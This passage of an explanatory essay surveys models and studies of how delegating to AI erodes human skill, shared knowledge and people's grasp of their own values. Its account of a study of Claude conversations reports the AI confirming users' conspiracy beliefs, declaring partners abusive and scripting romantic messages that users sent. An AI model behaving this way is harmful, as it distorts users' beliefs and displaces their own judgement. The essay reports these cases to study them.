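rate of change of *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

Here (1 − *s*)² is the planner's average error score when working alone, and (1 − *a*)² is the AI's. At a skill of 0.5 the score is 0.25, and at 0.8 it is 0.04. When the planner's score is higher than the AI's, the bracket is positive and the planner delegates more; when it is lower, the planner delegates less. The constant κ sets how quickly the planner adjusts, and *p*(1 − *p*) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

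The planner in this model compares their own results with the AI's and shifts towards whichever is better, as a sensible manager would tell them to. But they don't consider how delegating will affect their future skill.

Suppose first that the planner's employer fixes the share of tasks delegated, *p*. The planner's skill then settles where practice and decay balance, at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the strength of decay. If Δ is 2, a planner who delegates half of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. One who delegates a tenth ends up at about 0.82, and one who delegates nine-tenths at about 0.05. Starting skill doesn't affect these results. This is ordinary, predictable rustiness, and the skill will recover if the employer reduces the share.

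When the planner can adjust how much they delegate, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the planner does everything alone and reaches full skill. In the other, the planner delegates everything and their skill falls to 0, which in this model stands for whatever ability people keep without any practice. The outcome depends on where the planner starts.

Changes in skill and delegation reinforce each other. If the planner's skill falls below the AI's, they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind. The reverse happens if their skill rises above the AI's. The boundary between the two outcomes is easiest to find when the planner is exactly as good as the AI, because delegation is momentarily steady and the outcome depends on whether skill is rising or falling. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, practice and decay balance when the planner delegates exactly 1/3 of tasks.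 At 30 per cent, practice adds 0.35 and decay subtracts 0.30, so the planner improves and overtakes the AI. At 40 per cent, practice adds 0.30 and decay subtracts 0.40, so the planner declines and falls behind.

For other planners, the boundary is a curve that rises with skill, so experts can safely delegate more than beginners. Two planners might both start by delegating 30 per cent of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, and adjust at Huang and Vishnoi's default speed (κ = 3). The first starts with a skill of 0.5 and ends up fully skilled. The second starts with a skill of 0.4, where the boundary is about 24 per cent, and ends up delegating everything. The second planner's skill improves for a while, to about 0.43, but the AI is still better, so they keep delegating more until their skill decays faster than practice builds it.

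Delegating helps the second planner at first. Working alone would give an average error score of 0.36, and delegating 30 per cent of the tasks reduces it to about 0.33. In the long run the score settles at 0.25, the AI's own level. Steady practice without the AI would eventually have reduced it to 0, but the planner never sees that result. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI gains from delegating at first, but after a finite time does worse than they would have done without the AI.

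### Why better AI can make the loss more likely

A more skilled AI makes delegation safer for the work itself, but Huang and Vishnoi prove that it also moves the boundary down for people of every skill level, so more starting points lead to full delegation and low skill. The table shows the tipping point for someone exactly as good as the AI, with a decay strength of 2. The last column shows how long someone who starts at a skill of 0.4 and never uses the AI needs to catch up with it.

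| Skill of the AI | Share of tasks delegated at the tipping point | Time needed to match the AI by practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 unit |
| 0.8 | 1/9 | 7 units |
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 15 units |

The tipping point falls for two reasons. First, a person now has to do better than 0.8, instead of 0.5, before they stop increasing their delegation, so the comparison favors the AI over a wider range of skills. Second, a highly skilled person gains less from practice and loses more to decay. At a skill of 0.8, someone who delegates a third of their tasks gains 0.13 from practice and loses 0.53 to decay, whereas at 0.5 the two were equal.

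An AI upgrade can therefore change the outcome for a planner even if the planner's habits stay the same. The planner with a skill of 0.5 who delegated 30 per cent was heading for full skill. If the AI improves from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundary for that planner drops to 1/9 or lower, and delegating 30 per cent leads to the opposite result. The problem also stays hidden for longer with the better AI, because more time passes before the planner would have done better alone.

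*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model that predicts a sudden change instead of a gradual decline, with a threshold at an AI capability of about 0.85 on the model's own scale. In this model, people who have become dependent recover extremely slowly, and occasional AI failures help by strengthening people's own abilities. The 0.85 figure comes from one set of equations, and Huang and Vishnoi's model has no single threshold of this kind.

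### How far the one-person model can be trusted

The long-run loss of performance in the model depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Real planners don't become perfect. Suppose that nobody can forecast traffic with a skill above 0.7, however long they practise, and that the AI has a skill of 0.9. The AI is then always the better forecaster, so everyone who uses it ends up delegating everything. They still lose their skill, but the forecasts are better than any human could have made. As AI systems overtake the best human experts at more tasks, the model's prediction of worse performance will apply to fewer of them.

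The model also leaves out what people learn from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi test this in a variant where the planner studies the AI's forecasts and moves towards its level of skill, which raises the low-skill outcome above 0. If studying builds skill as strongly as disuse erodes it, the planner ends up with half the AI's skill, or 0.4 for an AI at 0.8. If studying is three times as strong, they end up with three-quarters. So a planner who reads the forecasts carefully can remain fairly competent while delegating everything, though always less so than the AI. Many people won't read them that carefully, because they delegated to save time.

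Huang and Vishnoi also found two outcomes with a boundary between them in the other variants they tried. They let the AI be good at some tasks and bad at others, gave the person several skills instead of one, and let the AI's results depend partly on its user's skill. When people overestimate the AI, more of them end up with low skill. For some variants, the evidence is a simulation rather than a proof.

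Huang and Vishnoi say they wanted to capture the general pattern and did not fit the model to data, so none of this shows that the equations describe real people. They chose a decay strength of 2 as an illustration. With a strength of 0.5, the planner who always delegates half of their tasks would keep a skill of 2/3 instead of 1/3. The model also doesn't measure time in years, so the decline could take two years or forty. Researchers could test the model's prediction that, among people who use the same AI, those who start on different sides of the boundary will diverge, even if they were nearly identical at first.

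### A model of a whole society

A planner who loses skill in this way mostly harms their own future work, while each firm in the ten-firm example damaged a shared pool of knowledge. That example covered only one round. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) follows such a pool over many generations of decision-makers.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans for retirement. The two are worth more together than apart, and the model takes this to an extreme by assuming that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom but knows nothing about the disease can't treat the patient.

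In this model, people acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, and general knowledge is a by-product of solving their own problems. For example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug to get their own system working again. In doing so, they learn something that would help other engineers, who may hear about it or read it online. The engineer gets almost none of that wider benefit, so it doesn't affect how hard they try.

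General knowledge also goes out of date, because diseases, technologies and markets change. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it, *X*, by how precisely people can estimate the current state of the world. The stock changes from one period to the next according to

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *K*) + Σ²

where *K* is the new knowledge that everyone's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in a period. Suppose that Σ² is 0.1. If the stock is 5 and people add another 5, next period's stock is 1 / (0.1 + 0.1), which is 5 again. If they add only 2, it falls to about 4.1. If they add nothing, it falls to 3.3, then to 2.5, then to 2.

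The AI in the model gives each person accurate advice about their own case, and in the basic version it adds nothing to general knowledge. Better advice and more general knowledge have opposite effects on people's effort.

Suppose a doctor succeeds only by being right about both the disease and the patient. General medical knowledge gives the doctor a 90 per cent chance of being right about the disease. The doctor has a 60 per cent chance of being right about the patient without studying the case, and an 80 per cent chance after studying it. Studying therefore raises the overall chance of success from 54 to 72 per cent, which is worth a good deal of effort. Suppose an AI then gives the doctor a 90 per cent chance of being right about the patient without study, or 95 per cent with it. Studying now raises the overall chance of success only from 81 to about 86 per cent, so many doctors will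 skip it. Their patients are still better off than before, because the chance of success has risen from 72 to 81 per cent.

But doctors who studied their cases also used to notice when the disease was changing, and the profession learned from them. Suppose they stop studying cases, and after some years doctors have only a 50 per cent chance of being right about the disease. The chance of success falls to 45 per cent, lower than before the AI arrived, although the AI's advice about patients is as accurate as ever. A doctor who went back to studying cases would now gain only 2.5 percentage points, so the loss of general knowledge has removed most of the remaining reason to learn.

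None of these doctors made a mistake. In each period, the people in the model use the AI's advice in the way that is best for them. Given the knowledge they inherited, more accurate advice always helps them. The harm falls on people in later periods, who inherit less knowledge.

### When does knowledge collapse?

Acemoglu and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" to mean that a society's general knowledge falls to zero and stays there. In their model, whether this can happen depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. An elasticity of 4 means that if the reward falls by 1 per cent, people reduce their effort by about 4 per cent. A society can lose all its general knowledge if the elasticity is above 4, but if it is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge keeps some, however accurate the AI becomes.

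The number comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge. Suppose that general knowledge is already scarce, that people make just enough effort to maintain it, and that the stock then halves. Maintaining the smaller stock takes only a quarter as much effort, because less of it is lost as the world changes. But the reward for effort also falls, because context-specific knowledge is worth less when people have little general knowledge. In the model, the reward falls to about 71 per cent of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a half, which is more than the quarter they need, so the stock grows again. With an elasticity of 4, they cut it to exactly a quarter, which keeps the stock at its new level. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

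Above an elasticity of 4, the result resembles the two planners. If the AI is not too accurate, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, and one that starts with too little loses it all. A more accurate AI raises the amount needed at the start, and beyond a certain accuracy no amount is enough. At that point, the level of knowledge a society can sustain in the long run drops from well above zero straight to zero.

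A society can tolerate more accurate AI if it is better at pooling what its members learn, through publications, professional bodies or the internet. Pooling always makes people better off in this model, but its protective effect grows slowly. Once a community is large, each doubling of the number of people who share knowledge raises the tolerable accuracy by about the same amount.

Under a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare first rises or stays at its peak as AI advice becomes more accurate, and then falls. This result is less dramatic than collapse but may matter more, because it doesn't require an elasticity above 4. Welfare eventually falls because advice that is already very good can't improve much, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm when little is left. The best level of accuracy is therefore limited, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately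 making the AI's advice less accurate. If pooling is very good and the elasticity is above 4, the best level is more than 80 per cent of the way to the point of collapse. A society that aimed for it would have little room for error, particularly as nobody knows where that point is.

### Grandmothers, synthetic data and other objections

Everyone in this society is identical, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problems. The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies contain older people with a different role. In every human population that anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and they spend much of their effort helping younger people. Experienced engineers, doctors and teachers do something similar when they train others and correct mistakes. An AI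 that solves cases gives them no reason to stop, because they don't do this work to solve a case of their own.

Robbins correctly argues that even a few such people would change the model's mathematics. The stock of knowledge could no longer settle at zero. In the earlier example, people had to add 5 units of knowledge each period to keep the stock at 5. If nearly everyone stopped learning and a few dedicated experts added just 0.1, the stock would settle at about 0.95. With a fiftieth of the former effort, the experts would preserve almost a fifth of the knowledge, because a small stock takes little effort to maintain.

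Keeping only a fifth of the stock of knowledge is still a large loss. With a stock of 5, the model's people get the general part of a decision right about 97 per cent of the time, and with 0.95 they get it right about 67 per cent of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves consider a steady inflow of knowledge that does not depend on people's learning, and they find that the stock stays above zero but still falls as AI advice improves. Robbins's safeguard also needs a continuing supply of experts. A 60-year-old engineer who can correct an AI today spent decades solving problems without one. If today's 25-year-olds don't do the same, the safeguard may last for only one more generation. It will last longer if professions deliberately train some people for this role, and Robbins wants them to create such positions.

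The inflow Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind was synthetic data, which is knowledge that AI systems generate without human help. Their basic model assumes there is none, but that is already false in some fields. For example, OpenAI's computer-checked proofs add to general knowledge in mathematics without anybody studying a case. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create real novelty where a game, a program or a formal proof provides a clear test of correctness. They doubt that it can where checking is slow or expensive. For instance, a town can't quickly find out whether closing a railway line will empty its villages, and the line will be gone before it knows.

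AI might also help people share what they already know. Acemoglu and colleagues add this to their model and find that general knowledge still runs out when advice is very accurate, unless sharing improves fast enough as the AI gets better. People can also acquire the two kinds of knowledge separately, by studying a subject for its own sake or by solving a case and learning little that helps others. If a small amount of effort is enough to maintain a lot of general knowledge, collapse requires an elasticity higher than 4. These extensions narrow the conditions for collapse, but good advice still weakens the incentive to learn.

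People may also start learning again when the AI fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so more people do it, until so few are learning that the copied knowledge is out of date and the population is no better off than if copying were impossible. Collins and colleagues find that the paradox also holds when people copy from an AI, but that it disappears if people can learn for themselves whenever copying fails. This safeguard works in fields where failure is obvious. A programmer knows at once when code doesn't run, but a doctor whose patient recovers slowly may never know that a better treatment existed.

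Other critics think the model is too optimistic. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that it leaves out markets, which pay well for predictions about particular people and poorly for checking claims and repeating studies. If so, companies would have reason to promote the kind of advice that discourages learning, and little reason to maintain shared knowledge. Fetzer adds that some knowledge may have collapsed without AI, and suggests that Britain lost skilled trades when employers could no longer count on keeping the workers they trained. That explanation is a conjecture, but its mechanism resembles the model's, because the benefit of training went to someone other than the employer who provided it.

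The likelihood of collapse depends above all on the elasticity, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate, as they call their analysis purely theoretical. A value above 4 is a demanding condition, since economists usually find that people's working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning may respond more strongly, because asking an AI is much easier than changing one's working hours, but nobody has shown that it responds at least four times as strongly. Professional standards also reduce the response, since medical students have to complete their training whether or not an AI could diagnose the patients. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) distinguishes what the model shows from what popular summaries claim, and concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed. The model gives better grounds for expecting some decline in shared knowledge in fields where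 people learn mainly by handling their own cases and AI can't yet replace what they used to find out.

### From lost skill to lost reasons

Both models concern skill and knowledge rather than understanding the reasons for a decision. The people in them already know what counts as success. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an outside evaluator marks the planner's work against a fixed target. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone wants predictions that are close to the truth. The town's hardest question is how many minutes of drivers' time a village's only train is worth, and it has no such target until somebody decides what the town values.

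Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to that question in an example about investment. People who study finance learn about shares and bonds, and they also come to recognise their own needs and form preferences, such as how much risk they are willing to take. Someone who accepts an AI's portfolio may never go through this process. The equations don't capture this loss, because they assume that a person's attitude to risk exists before the person thinks about it, and that an AI can estimate it as well as the person can.

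To show how this understanding is lost, a model would have to track how many of the people responsible for a decision still understand the reasons for it, in addition to tracking skill and general knowledge. It would also have to assume that people learn the reasons mainly by taking part in the decision, that they forget them or leave and are replaced by people who never knew them, and that nothing else, such as a written record or an explanation from the AI, can make up for the loss.

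Small losses of understanding could add up quickly. Suppose that 15 per cent of a town's councillors and officials leave each year, and that newcomers can learn the reasons for the budget only from a real debate. Five years after the last such debate, 44 per cent of those in office would have been there for it, and after ten years, 20 per cent. The town would lose its understanding gradually, with no noticeable drop in any one year, even though no one had forgotten anything.

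The town would also get less warning than the people in the two models. A planner can discover that their forecasts have become worse than the AI's, and a doctor may notice that treatments are failing. But a council can keep getting good budgets even when it no longer understands the reasons behind them.

In another respect, reasons are easier to keep than a skill such as forecasting traffic, because they can be written down. Officials who study a short record of each year's decision could still answer a resident's question even if they had lost every skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model. But they would have to get the reasons from somewhere, and if the AI also wrote the record, someone would still need to know enough about transport to tell whether it was true.

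## What have experiments and field studies measured?

Researchers have begun testing programmers, doctors, students and chatbot users to see whether people who use AI keep the knowledge they need to check its work. In most of these studies, people learn less from a task when an AI does it for them. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have is weaker and mixed. Hardly anyone has measured whether people forget the reasons for decisions or lose track of what they want.

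### Learning with an AI's help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half of them could use a chat assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio, could work out what pieces of code did, and could find errors.

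Programmers with the AI averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it about 67 per cent. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in a hundred such trials. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

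How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
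| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny, and the highest score comes from two people. Participants also chose how they worked, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener learners who would have done well anyway. The table therefore can't show that people who usually delegate would learn more by asking about concepts instead.

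The trial took about an hour, so it doesn't show what programmers would know after using Trio every day for a year. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them all the same fee, which gave them little reason to learn, and less than someone who will have to maintain the code. On the other hand, the assistant was GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which don't require them to write questions as they go.

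Essay writers may also learn less when an AI does the work. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays over three sessions with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the chatbot users wrote without tools and those who had used no tools wrote with the chatbot. Some of the effects persisted in the former chatbot users.

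Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how the results were reported. The fourth session is especially weak evidence, because it split 18 people between two conditions. Weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show damage, since people who do less of the work would probably show less brain activity. Participants' trouble recalling their essays is more relevant to delegation, because people who can't remember what they argued will find it hard to defend.

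Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with an AI's help, but not after the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants were no worse off than before, and if they keep the AI, they may never need the skill. The problem is more serious for a profession as a whole, because its beginners have to become experts.

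In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to request its help, and then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase, and people requested it more often when it cost them less. The paper links the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning, so a different kind of help might have had a different effect.

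*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It compares signs of AI use in their practice records with their later performance, including in contests that forbid AI. Most users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice shifted more towards AI tended to do better without it.

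The paper favours a selection effect as the explanation for this pattern. Elite contests admit only people who have acquired the skill, so programmers who let AI do their practice never qualify. If so, the successful users show that learning with AI is possible, but not how many of those who try it will succeed. The pattern also resembles the divergence that Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts, in which skilled people can use AI and keep improving while others fall behind, but selection is the simpler explanation.

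Other experiments on learning have produced similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI can improve people's results while they have it, but that their later performance without it is repeatedly the same or worse. The outcome varies a good deal with how the AI is designed to help. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The analysis covers a much longer period than any of the experiments, but other things in students' lives also changed during those ten years.

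### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

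Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed or detection may have varied with the season. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

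A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
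|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no clear difference to the others. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients in each phase, neither group had become clearly better or worse by the end. The less experienced doctors' unadjusted figure was better at the end than at the start, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

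Timing could explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. That would be ordinary rustiness, which is much less worrying than a loss that reinforces itself. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the software. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about it.

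But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which may have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found detection without AI held steady, but it has the same problem.

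Even if the Polish result is right, the loss of skill affects only patients whom doctors examine without AI. A hospital could respond by using AI for every patient. Its patients might do well, but its doctors would get no practice working without AI, and nobody would find out how much skill they had left until the AI failed.

### Accepting wrong answers

A doctor who has become worse at finding polyps may also become worse at noticing when the AI misses one. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a study from the Wharton business school, tested how often people notice an AI's mistakes, using puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost 11 dollars together, and the notebook costs 10 dollars more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 1 dollar, but it costs 50 cents.

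In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

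People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people who worked alone, and they weren't significantly less confident if the chatbot had given them more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

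The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of the people who "followed" its wrong answers would have made the same mistakes without it. Those answers were the ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and people who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

Consulting the chatbot was also reasonable. Even though it was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles on average, 5 percentage points more than people without it. On these figures, access would improve people's results as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Current AI systems do far better than that on puzzles like these. Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a better system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not know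 when or why they have done so.

Two further experiments tested the effects of time pressure and of rewards combined with feedback. With only 30 seconds for each puzzle, people did worse overall. Frequent users of the chatbot still solved 71 per cent of puzzles when it was right, but only 12 per cent when it was wrong. In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among people who had neither the reward nor the feedback. Rewards and feedback together can therefore make people check an AI more carefully, although participants who had both still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw.

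The reward and feedback also removed the benefit of using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People who received them solved 64 per cent of the puzzles without the chatbot and 63 per cent with it. The first figure is rather uncertain because it comes from one puzzle per person.

A council that approves a budget gets no reward or quick feedback. It may take years to learn that a recommendation was bad, and it may never learn that another one would have been better. Puzzles are also a poor model of a budget because they have a single right answer that anyone can check. Unlike a council, the participants didn't have to defend their answers to the public. The experiments show how readily people accept wrong answers, but they can't show whether people accept them more readily over time, because participants used the chatbot in only one session.

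### Personal decisions in real conversations

To learn what people want, rather than what they can do, researchers have to study decisions with no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at such decisions in 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

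Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade this person that the forest is worthless scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure a person who knows the facts into putting economic needs first. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express what the person thinks, and the person might send it to save time. They don't count losing a skill as disempowerment by itself, such as when someone who has a satellite navigation system forgets how to navigate by the stars.

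Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a person values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had another Claude model rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Consulting a doctor also carries such potential, because the doctor could mislead the patient, even if the doctor never does.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

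In some of the severe cases, the AI confirmed users' belief that they were victims of elaborate conspiracies. In others, it declared a user's partner abusive or narcissistic and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. It also wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users came back for the next message without working out what they wanted to say. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom argued with them.

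Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some of the second group had sent messages that the AI drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no user in that week's sample who had clearly taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own. This is weak evidence that users don't take on such judgements, because the method depends on them noticing the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and somebody who has lost track of what they want is unlikely to report it.

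Disempowerment potential seems to be becoming more common. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, as AI systems make fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations may make up more of the ratings.

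Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but much less often when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgement. This difference results partly from the method, since Sharma and colleagues identified many of those cases by the regret users expressed. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

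A company that trained an AI only to earn good ratings might therefore teach it to give verdicts and scripts. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores an AI's responses during training. They used it to score responses to 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring responses did not much change how common such answers were. At least in this test, this kind of training would not have made the problem much worse or corrected it.

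All these rates are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test of agreement on a four-level scale. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it can't show whether a person asks for more scripts over time.

### The losses that remain unmeasured

Researchers have studied the loss of skill far more than the other two kinds of loss. The programming trial comes closest to measuring knowledge of reasons, because people who can't find the error in a piece of code don't know when it would be wrong. The essay writers' trouble with recall is similar. But both studies tested individuals on work they had just done, and neither tested whether people knew why an organisation had made a decision or what would have changed it. Only the study of conversations covers people's knowledge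 of their own wants, and it mostly measured the potential for harm.

The studies that can establish a cause are too short to show whether losses add up over time. Shen and Tamkin's trial and the Wharton experiments each tested people in a single session. The studies of Codeforces and tutoring software cover many years but did not randomly assign who used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes the same problem more generally. Experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while AI companies' usage data are vast but record only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper concludes that neither kind of evidence could settle whether AI is eroding learning at scale.

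A better study could take, say, 60 towns that buy the same budget system and randomly assign their councils to two groups. In the first group, councils see the system's recommendation and approve or change it as they like. In the second, each council has to write down how it would divide the money, and why, before it sees the recommendation. Both groups use the same software, so any difference between them would come from how they use it.

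Each year for at least five years, the researchers would test a few officials in every town, choosing different people each time so that the tests didn't keep anyone in practice. They would measure skill by asking the officials to draw up a budget for an unfamiliar town without AI. They would measure knowledge of reasons by asking what the system would recommend if the officials' own town had a second bridge, and why. They could then check the answers by running the system with a second bridge.

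Whether officials know what they want is harder to test, because there is no correct answer. The researchers could ask them to choose between budgets that trade faster journeys against better-connected villages, and to say what would change their minds. Some weeks later, they could offer the same choices in different words. An official whose choices change with the wording, and who can't give a reason for any of them, probably has no settled view. One who chooses consistently may still be repeating what the system has always done, so an official's reasons are better evidence than consistency.

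The gap between the two groups should widen every year if the losses add up, but level off if councils are only out of practice. Newcomers would be especially informative, because after five years those in the first group might have few colleagues who could explain the budget to them. The researchers could also switch off the system for one budget in a few towns after two years, and in a few others after five, to see whether towns that had delegated for longer took longer to recover.

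The hardest part might be making sure the second group did its own thinking. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A busy council could also ask a chatbot to write its reasons, so the researchers would have to sit in on some meetings.

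## If an AI decides better, why should people know the reasons?

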